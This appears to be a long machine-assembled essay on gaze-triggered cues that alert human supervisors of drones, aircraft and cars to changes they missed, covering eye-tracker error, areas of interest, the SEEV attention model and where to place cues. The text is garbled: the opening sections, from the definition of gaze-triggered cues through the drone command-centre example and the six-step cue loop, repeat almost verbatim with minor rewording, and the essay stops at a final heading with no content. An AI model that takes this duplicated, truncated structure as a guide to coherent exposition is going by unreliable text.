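# Gaze-triggered attention cues for people who supervise semi-autonomous systems

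## Why supervisors miss changes, and how an eye tracker can trigger a cue

A gaze-triggered cue is a signal that a computer gives only when a person's eye movements suggest that they have missed something. It can be a flashing outline, a line of text or a spoken phrase. Researchers design these cues for supervisory control, in which a person monitors automated systems and steps in only occasionally. Examples include flying an airliner on autopilot, driving a partly automated car and overseeing several drones. The automation does the routine work, but the person has to notice and handle the exceptions.

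Most alarms are event-triggered, meaning they go off whenever an event occurs, regardless of where the operator is looking. In a busy control room, this can produce a stream of signals about things the operator already knows. Designers of gaze-triggered cues want to leave those signals out. An eye tracker, usually a camera system that estimates where on a screen someone is looking, records what the operator has looked at, and the cue appears only for what they haven't. This depends on inferring what the operator knows from where they looked, which is less reliable than it sounds.

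### One commander, three drones

*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes a simulated command centre that shows the problem well. A mission commander has to get a political convoy through hostile territory. Three semi-autonomous drones, each with a computer-simulated operator, scan the ground ahead for missile sites, and a strike team destroys what they find. The commander works with three 70-inch displays and a 55-inch tabletop touchscreen. The central display shows a map of the convoy, the known threats and the areas already scanned, plus a timeline of strikes and losses. A second display shows each drone's condition and a message log. The commander uses the tabletop to give orders, such as holding or rerouting the convoy or sending a drone somewhere else.

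Suppose enemy artillery destroys one of the drones while the commander is looking down at the tabletop. The map display shows the loss. Nobody is now scanning the stretch of road that the drone was covering, and the convoy is still moving toward it.

Supervisors can miss a change because of change blindness, the failure to notice a visible change, often because attention was elsewhere or something interrupted the view. A change usually comes with a flicker of motion that draws the eye. If a blink or a turn of the head hides that moment, the person has to compare the new picture with a memory of the old one, and people are bad at this. For example, if a drone disappears from a map while someone is away, the map still looks normal when they return. Because commanders are often interrupted, Jei and colleagues took participants away from the displays twice in every trial to do a different task.

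In inattentional blindness, by contrast, nothing interrupts the view. The person may even be looking at the right spot, but is busy with something else and does not see what they did not expect. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, viewers followed one part of the action in a video, and almost half could miss a "gorilla" that walked through the scene. Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, give an example from the cockpit. Before take-off, pilots check by eye that the wing flaps are extended. On Spanair flight 5022 the setting was wrong, the check did not catch it, and the aircraft crashed.

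Both failures damage situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of what one supervises, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley, whose definition is standard, treats these as three levels, and a person can have the first without the others. The commander may see that a drone is gone without working out that the next stretch of road is now unscanned, or may work that out but not realise that the convoy will get there before a replacement can.

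### From event to cue

Gaze-triggered systems differ a good deal in their details, but the basic loop is much the same. With the lost drone as the event, it runs like this:

1. The software registers the event. In a simulation this is trivial, because the program that destroyed the drone also runs the display. In a car, cameras and recognition software first have to find the cyclist.
2. The tracker delivers a stream of gaze positions, and the software groups them into fixations, the short pauses of the eye on one spot during which a person takes in most visual detail. It then assigns each fixation to an area of interest, a marked region of the display such as the timeline or the message box.
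3. The software checks whether a fixation has fallen in the area that shows the loss. If so, the loop ends there and the commander gets no cue.
4. If not, it waits for a set delay, in case the commander gets there unprompted. Jei and colleagues allow three seconds.
5. When the delay runs out with no look at the area, the cue appears. In the command centre this is a warning message, a change of colour or a blinking box, depending on the event.
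6. Once the operator looks at the area, the software withdraws the cue.

Michanetzi, Fotopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Pilot Situational Awareness Using a Gaze-Based Assisted Adaptive Interface*, tested a simple gaze-triggered cue. Their 34 participants, mostly students, flew a simulated aircraft on an upper screen while red and blue symbols drifted across a moving map on a lower one. If a participant's gaze rested on a symbol for a tenth of a second, the software counted it as seen. If a symbol reached the middle of the map unseen, the software put a white halo around it, then removed the halo when the participant first fixated on the symbol. The symbol's position triggers the cue, not a timer, which makes sense when urgency depends on how close something has come.

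Each of these settings is a compromise. A short delay produces cues for things the operator was about to look at anyway, which are effectively false alerts. A long delay avoids these unnecessary cues but uses up time that the convoy may not have. The three-second delay rests on a guess that a commander who has not checked the map by then was not going to check it soon. The tenth-of-a-second threshold in the flight study involves a similar guess, since a lower threshold would count a gaze that merely sweeps across a symbol as a look, and a higher one would miss a quick, competent glance.

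The size of the area of interest is harder to get right, because the software can miss looks at the target if the area is too small and count looks elsewhere if it is too large. In *How to choose the size of facial areas of interest*, Vehlen, Standard and Domes (2022) simulated people looking at the eyes, nose and mouth of a face, varying the quality of the tracker and the size of the areas. When the tracker was off by half a degree on average, the software assigned at least 96.7% of looks to the right feature, whatever the size of the areas. With an error of 1.5 degrees, the figure fell to between 33.4% and 79.8%, and larger areas caught some of the looks that small ones missed. They also simulated people staring at the forehead, about 1.6 degrees from the centre of the eyes. Even with the better tracker, when the areas were 2 degrees in radius, the software counted nearly all of those looks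 as looks at the eyes or another feature. With small areas, it correctly assigned more than 90% of them to no feature.

The same errors can occur when the areas cover drones instead of eyes and foreheads. If the software misses a real look, it irritates the operator with a false alert. If it credits a look that never happened, it gives no alert, and the lost drone goes unnoticed. Large areas therefore let more events go unnoticed, although they sound like the cautious choice. Where a missed event can kill people, I expect designers to prefer smaller areas and accept some false alerts, at least until the alerts become so frequent that operators ignore them.

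## Why supervisors miss changes, and how an eye tracker can trigger a cue

A gaze-triggered cue is a signal that a computer gives only when a person's eye movements suggest that they have missed something. It can be a flashing outline, a line of text or a spoken phrase. Researchers design such cues for supervisory control, in which a person monitors automated systems and steps in occasionally. Examples include flying an airliner on autopilot, driving a partly automated car and overseeing several drones. The automation does the routine work, and the person must notice exceptions in order to handle them.

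Most alarms are event-triggered, meaning they go off whenever an event occurs, regardless of where the operator is looking. In a busy control room, this can produce a stream of signals about things the operator already knows. Gaze-triggered cues are designed to leave out those signals. An eye tracker, usually a camera system that estimates where on a screen someone is looking, records what the operator has looked at, and the cue appears only for what they have not looked at. This method infers what the operator knows from where they looked, which is less reliable than it sounds.

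### One commander, three drones

The simulated command centre in *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) shows the problem well. A mission commander has to get a political convoy through hostile territory. Three semi-autonomous drones, each with a computer-simulated operator, scan the ground ahead for missile sites, and a strike team destroys what they find. The commander works with three 70-inch displays and a 55-inch tabletop touchscreen. The central display shows a map of the convoy, known threats and scanned areas, plus a timeline of strikes and losses. A second display lists each drone's condition and logs messages. The commander uses the tabletop to hold or reroute the convoy, or to send a drone somewhere else.

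Suppose enemy artillery destroys one of the drones while the commander is looking down at the tabletop. The map display shows the loss. Nobody is now scanning the stretch of road the drone was covering, and the convoy is still moving toward it.

Supervisors can miss a change because of change blindness, the failure to notice a visible change, often because attention was elsewhere or something interrupted the view. A change usually comes with a flicker of motion that draws the eye. If a blink or a turn of the head hides that motion, the person has to compare the new picture with a memory of the old one, which people do poorly. For example, if a drone disappears from a map while someone is away, the map still looks normal when they return. Commanders are often interrupted, so Jei and colleagues took their participants away from the displays twice in every trial to do a different task.

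In inattentional blindness, by contrast, nothing interrupts the view, but a person who is busy with something else does not see what they did not expect, even though their eyes may be on the right spot. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, viewers followed one part of the action in a video, and almost half could miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) gives an example from the cockpit. Before take-off, pilots check by eye that the wing flaps are extended. On Spanair flight 5022 the setting was wrong, the check did not catch it, and the aircraft crashed.

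Both failures damage situation awareness. The standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: knowing the current state of what one supervises, understanding what it means, and anticipating what is likely to happen next. A person can have the first without the others. The commander may see that a drone is gone without working out that the next stretch of road is now unscanned, or may work that out but not realise that the convoy will get there before a replacement can.

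### From event to cue

Gaze-triggered systems differ a good deal in their details, but the basic loop is much the same. With the lost drone as the event, it runs like this:

1. The software registers the event. In a simulation this is trivial, because the program that destroyed the drone also runs the display. In a car, cameras and recognition software first have to find the cyclist.
2. The tracker delivers a stream of gaze positions, and the software groups them into fixations, the short pauses of the eye on one spot during which a person takes in most visual detail. It then assigns each fixation to an area of interest, a marked region of the display such as the timeline or the message box.
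3. The software checks whether a fixation has fallen in the area that shows the loss. If so, the loop ends there and the commander gets no cue.
4. If not, it waits for a set delay, in case the commander gets there unprompted. Jei and colleagues allow three seconds.
5. When the delay runs out with no look at the area, the cue appears. In the command centre this is a warning message, a change of colour or a blinking box, depending on the event.
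6. Once the operator looks at the area, the software withdraws the cue.

*Improving Pilot Situational Awareness Using a Gaze-Based Assisted Adaptive Interface* (Michanetzi, Fotopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple gaze-triggered cue. Its 34 participants, mostly students, flew a simulated aircraft on an upper screen while red and blue symbols drifted across a moving map on a lower one. If a participant's gaze rested on a symbol for a tenth of a second, the software counted it as seen. A symbol that reached the middle of the map unseen got a white halo, which disappeared when the participant first fixated on it. The symbol's position triggers the cue, rather than a timer, which makes sense when urgency depends on how close something is.

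Each of these settings is a compromise. A short delay produces cues for things the operator was about to look at anyway, while a long delay avoids those cues but uses time the convoy may not have. The three-second delay assumes that a commander who has not checked by then was not going to check soon. The flight study's threshold of a tenth of a second is a similar compromise, because a lower threshold would count a gaze that merely sweeps across a symbol as a look and a higher one would miss a quick, competent glance.

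The size of the area of interest is harder to get right. Vehlen, Standard and Domes (2022), in *How to choose the size of facial areas of interest*, simulated people looking at the eyes, nose and mouth of a face, varying the tracker's accuracy and the size of the areas. With an average tracker error of half a degree, the software assigned at least 96.7% of looks to the right feature, more or less regardless of area size. With an error of 1.5 degrees, the figure fell to between 33.4% and 79.8%, and larger areas correctly captured some looks that small ones missed. But larger areas also captured looks aimed elsewhere. When simulated people looked at the forehead, about 1.6 degrees from the centre of the eyes, the software counted nearly all of those looks as looks at the eyes or another feature, even with the better tracker, if the areas were 2 degrees in radius. With small areas, it correctly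 assigned more than 90% of them to no feature.

If the software misses a real look at a drone, the operator gets an irritating false alert about something they already know. If it credits a look that never happened, the operator gets no cue. A larger area around each drone makes this second error more likely, so more events can go unnoticed. Where a missed event can kill people, smaller areas seem better despite some false alerts, at least until operators start to ignore the alerts. The software in the flight study by Michanetzi and colleagues also erred toward false alerts. It flagged every unseen symbol, but it also put halos on many symbols that participants had seen.

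### What a look proves

Mumaw and Billman wrote about airline pilots, whose trainers use eye trackers to judge how well the pilots monitor their instruments. They describe a sequence from fixation through awareness, understanding and projection to action, and the tracker records only the first step. This limitation matters more for live cues, because a trainer can at least question the pilot afterwards.

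Gaze does not always show what a person has noticed. Nobody can concentrate on a monitoring task for long without strain, and pilots take mental breaks in which their eyes stay on a display while they think about a holiday or a problem at home. A pilot may also stare at one instrument while trying to understand a complicated radio instruction. In both cases the tracker records a normal fixation. People also notice some things in their peripheral vision, such as a speed reading that is changing fast or a large movement by the other pilot. They often then turn to look, but the gaze record does not show that they had already noticed.

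Supervisors can look at an indicator without understanding what it means. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens put 20 pilots through a scenario in which the autopilot of a Boeing 747-400 was in the wrong mode during cruise, so the aircraft would not start down at the planned point. Four pilots made sure it was in the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label for the wrong mode but did not act, and many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised. A gaze-triggered cue would have stayed off for the nine who looked. It would have drawn the eyes of the other seven, who apparently never looked, to the label, but they might not have acted on it either.

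An experiment with a much simpler task provides contrary evidence. Eighty-six university students watched six dials whose pointers moved randomly at different speeds, and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. The experimenters scored how often each student looked at a dial within half a second of a crossing, and how often they pressed in time. Students who scored higher on the first measure generally scored higher on the second, with a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. After each 90-second video, the screen went blank and the students drew where the pointers had been. They put 57.7% on the correct side of the threshold, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and these recall scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with performance.

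Gaze therefore carries information about who is keeping up, but a cue has to be right about one event at a time, and for single crossings the correlation was 0.31. The correlation across people is higher because averaging over several hundred crossings per person reduces the effect of chance. Students pressed for 60.8% of the crossings they looked at and for 28.4% of those they did not. A trigger that relied on these looks would have sent no cue for the 39% of looked-at crossings that students missed, and would have sent unnecessary cues for the 28% of unlooked-at crossings that they caught. Some of that 28% is probably an artefact, because the videos contained roughly one crossing per second and a press of the space bar does not show which dial it was for. The experimenters conceded that there might be too many errors in both directions for real-time feedback. There is also nothing to misunderstand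 about a pointer crossing a line, so the task did not test for the kind of misunderstanding that the nine pilots had.

In *Measuring Driver Perception* (Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee, 2020), 13 drivers made 91 left turns at busy junctions in Delft, in a car that tracked both their gaze and the other road users. After each turn, the driver parked and tried to pick out the road users they had just met from a set of pictures that included decoys. Drivers had looked within 2 degrees, about a thumb's width at arm's length, of 72.8% of the road users that mattered for the turn. They recognised 36.1% of them, and gaze did not predict which. They also recognised 18% of the road users who never came within 10 degrees of their gaze. Drivers were tested about a minute after the encounter, so some of the failures are surely due to forgetting, and some of the 18% may be lucky guesses. Even so, the results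 make it hard to treat a fixation as proof that somebody saw something.

However, the absence of a fixation is better evidence that someone missed a change than a fixation is that they noticed it. Mumaw and Billman grant that awareness is unlikely without a fixation, except through peripheral vision. Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026) make a similar point with an advertisement in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*, a guide to areas of interest. If a viewer never looks anywhere near the brand logo, one can be confident that they did not notice it, but a fixation on the logo does not establish that they took it in. A gaze-triggered system therefore relies on the stronger inference when it shows a cue and on the weaker one when it withholds or withdraws a cue. Peripheral vision and tracker error cause false alerts. The system also fails silently when people look at a change without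 seeing it, or see it without understanding it, and gaze data cannot reveal these failures.

Mumaw and Billman prefer to judge awareness by what pilots do, and call appropriate control actions a possible "gold standard". That suits training, but a live cue has to arrive earlier. Stapel and colleagues point out that support is of little use if it comes only after the driver has failed to act. Designers can replace the yes-or-no check with an estimate from a model of how noticeable a signal is at a given angle, or from a classifier that separates missed warnings from seen ones, as in work with air traffic controllers.

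### How far off is the tracker?

All of this assumes that the tracker measures gaze position accurately. Accuracy is the distance between the reported and true gaze positions, in degrees of visual angle, so smaller is better. In *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026) put the accuracy of the video-based trackers in their laboratory at about 0.5 degrees. They also cite a study of people working face to face in which wearable trackers had offsets of 1.73 to 3.37 degrees. Tobii, which made the trackers in both the drone and the flight study, lists better figures in *Compare our eye trackers*, with 0.3 degrees for two models and 0.45 degrees under "ideal conditions" for a third.

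Conditions at work are seldom ideal for eye tracking. Clemotte, Velasco and colleagues tested an older model on ten people and measured an error of 2.46 degrees (*Accuracy and Precision of the Tobii X2-30 Eye-tracking under Non Ideal Conditions*). The four-camera system in the Delft car had a specified accuracy of down to 0.5 degrees but typically achieved 1.2 after calibration. In the command centre, Jei and colleagues could not calibrate the tracker properly for two of their 25 participants and had to drop those trials.

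A tracker can also lose the eyes. *Vision toolkit part 1. Neurophysiological foundations and experimental paradigms in eye-tracking research* explains that a tracker placed below a screen works only while the head stays inside a limited space, the head box, and often covers a single calibrated screen. The simplest form of the loop produces a cue both when data are lost and when the supervisor looks elsewhere, because in both cases no fixation is recorded in the area. A similar problem could occur in the drone study, where the tracker stood in front of the map display but another display also showed the state of the drones. A commander who read about the loss there could still get a cue on the map.

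An eye tracker's error on the screen equals the viewing distance times the tangent of the error angle, which is about 0.0175 for 1 degree. At 66 cm, a normal distance for a desk, an error of 1 degree shifts the gaze point by about 1.2 cm. Tobii gives nearly the same figure in a manual, 12 mm at 65 cm. At 2 m, a plausible distance for a wall display, the shift is 3.5 cm. The 2.46-degree error that Clemotte and colleagues measured would shift it by 8.6 cm at the same distance.

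Hooge and colleagues recommend a margin around each object at least as wide as the tracker's error. With a 1-degree margin on every side, a drone icon 2 cm across has an area of interest a little over 4 cm wide at the desk and 9 cm wide on the wall. Two such icons on the wall therefore need at least 9 cm between their centres to keep their areas from overlapping. If they are only 4 cm apart, the tracker can easily register a look at one drone as a look at its neighbour. The commander then gets no cue if the neighbour has just gone down, or a false alert if the lost drone is the one they were looking at. Part of the error is often a steady offset in one direction, so the same operator may get the same mistake repeatedly.

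Closely packed displays also make matters worse through crowding, in which an object becomes harder to identify when similar objects surround it, and more so the further it lies from the point of gaze. On a sparse screen, a person can recognise an icon while looking some way off it, so a large area of interest works for both the operator and the tracker. On a crowded screen, the operator has to look almost directly at the icon, which calls for a small area, but the tracker's error calls for a large one, so no setting satisfies both. The designer can spread the icons out, if there is room, or treat a whole panel as one area, which is roughly what Jei and colleagues did with their timeline, message box and map. A panel is easily big enough for the tracker, but if the trigger treats the map as a single area, a commander who is studying the convoy at one end will be counted as having seen a drone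 go down at the other.

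## Where a signal must appear to be noticed

A cue is a change on a display, so an operator can miss it for the same reasons they missed the event. Gaze-triggered cues are especially easy to miss because they appear only when the operator is looking somewhere else. If the software draws a blinking box around the lost drone while the commander is studying the convoy at the other end of the map, the box appears far from where the commander is looking. An item's eccentricity is the angle between it and the point a person is looking at. As eccentricity grows, people see less detail and crowding gets worse.

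An operator can notice a cue when their normal scanning reaches it or when the cue draws their eyes. Models of attention in cockpits cover both cases.

### Predicting where people look

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues began developing the SEEV model of visual attention in 2001. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates pilots. They give the formula as:

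P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(AOI) is the probability that a person looks at a given area of interest. The capital letters stand for properties of the area, and the small letters are weights for how much each property influences the person.

- Salience (S) is how strongly something stands out. In the NASA software it belongs to events, and an analyst scores it from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for flashing.
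- Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes or head to the area. It is the only term that lowers the total. The software divides the angle from the current fixation by 90 degrees, so an area 45 degrees away scores 0.5, and anything 90 degrees away or more scores 1.
- Expectancy (EX) is how often the person expects something to change there. Modellers use the real rate of change as a stand-in. In turbulence the horizon line on a light aircraft's attitude indicator moves constantly, so pilots check it often. In a steady descent the altimeter falls at a constant rate, and expectancy is low.
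- Value (V) is the importance of the information, or the cost of missing it.

Value depends on what the person is trying to do. In an example by Gore and colleagues, a pilot has two tasks, avoiding collisions (weighted 0.8) and holding speed and heading (weighted 0.2). The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display has a relevance of 0 to the first task and 0.4 to the second, so its value is 0.08. Because the salience scale runs up to 4, the sum of all the terms can exceed 1 and makes more sense as a score for comparing areas than as a probability.

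Byrne and Kirlik (2004), in *Integrated Modeling of Cognition and the Information Environment*, trace the model's use of expectancy to experiments by Senders in 1964 on how a dial's rate of change affects how often people look at it. They trace its use of value to later models that added a penalty for missing a signal. They also describe four experiments in which Wickens and colleagues used only expectancy and value to predict where trained pilots would look. The predictions accounted for about 80% of the variation in two of the experiments and about 95% in the other two.

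It is less clear how the two terms combine. The formula above adds expectancy and value, but Wickens's group was multiplying them at the time. Byrne and Kirlik had 15 students watch four gauges for an hour a day over five days. The gauges moved at different speeds, and an alarm on one could be worth eight times as many points as an alarm on another. Adding speed and value predicted how long the students looked at each gauge better than multiplying them, although these results cover only half of the planned sample. The difference matters most for events that nobody expects, because an important area where the operator expects no change still gets some looks because of its value if the terms add, but none if they multiply.

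*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a survey, distinguishes this descriptive form of SEEV from a prescriptive form, which leaves out salience and effort to show where a person should look. Comparing the two can show a designer which important areas are too far away or not salient enough. Moving a display closer reduces the effort of looking at it, and adding a cue makes it more salient. The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023) applies SEEV to the control screens of small drones, scoring each item on the four properties to estimate its share of the operator's attention. Analysts assign many of these scores by judgement, so the scores are probably better for comparing two layouts than for predicting what one operator will do.

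### From looking to noticing

SEEV describes routine scanning, and an extension called N-SEEV (the N stands for noticing) predicts how long a person takes to notice a single event. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe the method in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*. A simulated eye moves around a cockpit at two fixations per second, guided by the SEEV scores. The program then makes an event appear, with its own salience, expectancy and value. The eye usually reaches the event sooner if it is close by when the event appears. The researchers repeat this 1,000 times, and the noticing times vary because the eye starts from a different place in each run. If the eye has not reached the event within 7.5 seconds, the program counts a miss.

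A simplified calculation, which leaves out most of what N-SEEV does, illustrates how much the chance of missing an event depends on where it appears. It assumes that each fixation is independent of the last and that the event does nothing to attract the eye. At two fixations per second, a person makes 15 fixations in 7.5 seconds. If an area normally draws a share p of fixations, the chance that all 15 land elsewhere is (1 − p)^15. The miss rate is about 46% for an area that draws 5% of fixations, about 21% at 10%, and about 4% at 20%.

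The same arithmetic applies to the delay before a gaze-triggered cue. The three seconds that Jei and colleagues allow in the drone command centre would be six fixations at this rate. For an area that draws 10% of fixations, the cue would appear in 53% of cases because the operator would not have looked by then. In 61% of those cases, the operator would have looked within the next 4.5 seconds without the cue. For an area that draws 5%, the cue would appear in 74% of cases, and the operator would have looked without it in 37% of those. A single delay for the whole display therefore makes a larger share of cues unnecessary in the areas that operators check often. A designer could use a shorter delay for areas that operators rarely check and a longer one for the rest.

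N-SEEV counts an event as noticed once a person looks at it, so it leaves out failures like those of the nine pilots in the Boeing 747 study who looked at the wrong mode label and did not act. Its predicted miss rates are therefore too low, other things being equal.

*NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) compared the model with data from that 747 study and found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual scanning. In a simpler experiment on noticing autopilot mode changes, the correlations for noticing time and accuracy were above 0.95. However, the modellers chose the scan rate and the 7.5-second cut-off that best fitted this second experiment, so its higher correlations show that the model can reproduce the results, which is weaker evidence than predicting them in advance.

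### What pilots miss in simulators

In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues combined the results of 25 studies in which pilots in realistic simulators met something unexpected, such as another aircraft on the runway, a radio tower near the flight path or a warning light on the panel. The share of events that pilots missed in each condition averaged 32%.

The researchers called the first surprise in an experiment a "black swan" and distinguished it from later ones, when pilots already knew that things could go wrong. They also compared flights with and without two kinds of display. A highway-in-the-sky display draws the planned route on a cockpit screen as a tunnel for the pilot to fly through. A head-up display projects flight information onto a transparent surface in front of the pilot, who can read it while facing the outside view.

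| Comparison | Miss rates |
|---|---|
| Outside events: first surprise / later ones | 0.50 / 0.23 |
| Cockpit events: first surprise / later ones | 0.41 / 0.41 |
| First surprise outside: with / without highway-in-the-sky | 0.55 / 0.33 |
| Outside events: with / without head-up display | 0.36 / 0.27 |
| Cockpit events: with / without head-up display | 0.46 / 0.51 |

After pilots had met one surprise, they missed less than half as many of the later ones outside the window. Knowing that something might happen helped a great deal, even though the later events were often of a different kind. An earlier surprise made no difference for events inside the cockpit, which the researchers found surprising and attributed to other differences between the studies. The 0.50 figure may also be somewhat too high, because many of the studies behind it used a highway-in-the-sky display.

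That display seems to cause attentional tunnelling, in which a person keeps attending to one source of information and neglects others that matter. The display gives continuous guidance about the most important task, so in SEEV's terms it has high expectancy and high value. It also sits below the window, and a pilot following it has less reason to look up. The more useful a display is for the main task, the more unexpected events its user may miss elsewhere. A drone commander steering a convoy on a detailed tabletop map may well have the same problem.

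The head-up display result suggests that moving information closer to the eyes may not solve the problem. Pilots using a head-up display can look at the flight symbols and the runway at the same time, yet they missed more outside events with it than without it. In 1980, Fischer, Haines and Price found the same pattern when the event was an aircraft on the runway, though they did not test it statistically. Fadden, Wickens and Ververs confirmed it in a 2000 meta-analysis, which also found that head-up displays help with most tasks.

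One explanation is that people attend to the symbols and the outside scene as two separate groups. The symbols are usually bright green and stay still on the glass while the scene moves behind them, so switching between them takes a shift of attention even if the eyes don't move. An eye tracker would probably not detect that shift. *Objects, Pilots, and the Act of Attending (2003)*, a report on seven experiments about head-up displays, found that what pilots focused on also depended strongly on the task's demands and their own strategies.

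The evidence on head-up displays is mixed. For first surprises, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues found a miss rate of 0.37 with the display and 0.48 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison favored the head-up display because some flights without it, but none with it, used a highway-in-the-sky display.

The effect of location is even less certain. In the journal article, pilots missed 39% of events in the cockpit and 29% of those outside. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on the same project, reports the opposite pattern, with 19% missed on the panel and 55% outside. The two papers selected and grouped the studies differently. In both, pilots missed 50% of first surprises outside and 23% of later ones, so the effect of expectancy seems better supported than any general claim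 about whether events are easier to notice outside or on the panel.

The researchers then used N-SEEV to predict the miss rates in six of the conditions, in three pairs: first versus later surprises outside, later surprises outside versus in the cockpit, and first surprises outside with versus without the highway in the sky. The predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points and four were within seven, which is respectable for a model built to explain scanning. The model underestimated the effect of expectancy, possibly because a first surprise is different in kind from a second one.

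With only six independent points, a correlation at least that far from zero would turn up about one time in ten even if there were no real relationship. These six are not fully independent, because the miss rate for later surprises outside appears in two of the pairs. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues also say that they had no firm basis for the 7.5-second cut-off except that it gave the best fit to the earlier noticing experiment and the best correlation with these miss rates, so they tuned the model partly on the data they used to test it. In the simplified calculation above, changing the cut-off to five seconds raises the miss rate for an area with 5% of fixations from 46% to 60%, and changing it to ten lowers the rate to 36%. It seems reasonable to use N-SEEV to rank layouts, but not to promise that operators will miss a particular share of events.

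### Distance, clutter and expectation

The simulator studies differed in many ways at once, so they cannot isolate the effect of eccentricity. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2013), in *Great expectations*, varied it directly. Participants kept their eyes on a manual tracking task while watching for alerts on displays to the side. The alerts varied in how far they were from the tracking task, how much they stood out and how likely they were to appear in a given place. Participants missed more alerts in the unlikely places and took longer to detect the rest, and distance and clutter impaired detection more there. Expecting an alert in a certain place could partly make up for its being hard to see.

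Cues about rare events are easy to miss because they tend to appear where operators expect nothing. In *Modeling the control of visual attention in complex workspaces*, Steelman-Allen (2011) draws on two experiments in which participants followed a highway-in-the-sky display while watching for alerts at different distances. She recommends putting critical but unlikely alerts close to the central display and away from other items that move or change. Likely alerts can go further out if they require a less urgent response.

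Her advice to keep alerts away from moving items fits an experiment by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter (2004), *Why Pilots Miss the Green Box*. On many flight decks, a green box appears around the autopilot mode label when the mode changes. Nikolic and colleagues tested how well people noticed changes like this, varying the clutter and layout of the surrounding display and how much the change stood out. The box became less effective when its colour resembled the background or when nearby items were moving, even though the sudden appearance of a new object is one of the most reliable ways to attract attention in simple laboratory displays.

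This is probably because the flicker of a new object stands out on a still screen. On a live map, where icons drift and numbers update, the flicker is one of many changes. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens conclude in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that salience alone does not guarantee that an alert will capture attention. A designer who tests a blinking box on an empty screen will therefore overestimate how well it works in use. If several cues blink at once, each also makes the others harder to notice.

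The type of signal matters more the farther it appears from where the operator is looking. In *Peripheral Popout* (2017), Gutwin, Cockburn and Coveney tested how accurately people could pick out a target that differed from its surroundings. They used several kinds of difference, each at five strengths, and a wide range of angles from the centre of the display. People picked out moving targets accurately even when the motion was weak and far from the centre. Accuracy fell quickly with angle for the other kinds of difference, especially shape and colour. An operator looking at the next screen may therefore miss an icon turning from green to red, even if the change is obvious to a designer looking straight at it.

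### Four places to put a cue

The proximity compatibility principle, which Wickens and Melody Carswell set out in 1995, helps in deciding where to place a signal. It holds that a display should make two pieces of information perceptually close if a person has to combine them in one mental task, and keep them apart if the person has to concentrate on one and ignore the other. A display can make items perceptually close by placing them near each other, giving them the same colour, connecting them with a line or enclosing them in a common outline.

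A cue and its event belong to the same task, because the operator must work out what the cue refers to before acting on it. The principle therefore supports placing the cue next to the event, but the research on eccentricity supports placing it near where the operator is looking. For a gaze-triggered cue these are different places by definition, and most of the choices designers face come from this conflict.

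#### At the event

The halo in the flight study by Michanetzi and colleagues appeared around the symbol that the participant had missed. Pankok and Kaber (2014) tested a related idea on a cockpit traffic display, where the icons of high-risk aircraft blinked or changed colour. A cue placed at the event needs little explanation, because an operator who looks at the cue is already looking at the event. This placement also suits the trigger software, which can remove the cue after a single fixation because that fixation lands on both.

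The weakness of a gaze-triggered halo is that it appears away from where the operator is looking. An event-triggered cue sometimes appears close to the operator's gaze by chance, which lowers its average miss rate. This never happens with a gaze-triggered cue, because the software has already ruled out the cases in which the operator looked at the area. Experiments with event-triggered alerts therefore probably underestimate how often operators would miss gaze-triggered cues in the same positions. Results from Gutwin and colleagues suggest that motion or blinking would help more than a change of colour. A thick halo on a crowded map can also cover neighbouring icons, and no halo will help if the operator has turned to another display and can't see the map.

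#### At the point of gaze

The eye tracker measures roughly where the operator is looking, so the software can put the cue there. This reduces eccentricity to almost nothing and makes the cue very hard to overlook. But this position is also the most likely to hide something important, because the cue covers whatever the operator is examining. If the commander is reading the distance between the convoy and a missile site, a message about a lost drone should not cover that number.

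Klauck, Sugano and Bulling (2017), in *Noticeable or Distractive?*, studied notifications whose display depended on where the user was looking. They measured how well people confirmed the notifications and separately asked how distracting they were. Hueber, Jang and Borchers (2023), in *Attentive Notifications*, placed each smartphone notification as far from the user's gaze as possible, which reduced the overlap with what the user was viewing. That makes sense for a chat message that can wait. An alert about a lost drone is more urgent, but the operator still needs to see the rest of the map.

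A cue at the gaze point also has to direct the operator elsewhere, so it needs words, an arrow or some other pointer, which takes time to interpret. The software should not count a look at the cue as a look at the event, or it will withdraw the cue before the operator has found the drone. Experience with head-up displays shows that people can miss something directly in front of them if they are attending to a different layer of the same view.

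A cue offset slightly from the gaze point avoids covering the item the operator is looking at. With a tracker error of 1 or 2 degrees, however, an offset smaller than the error may still leave the cue on top of that item.

#### In an area that operators often view

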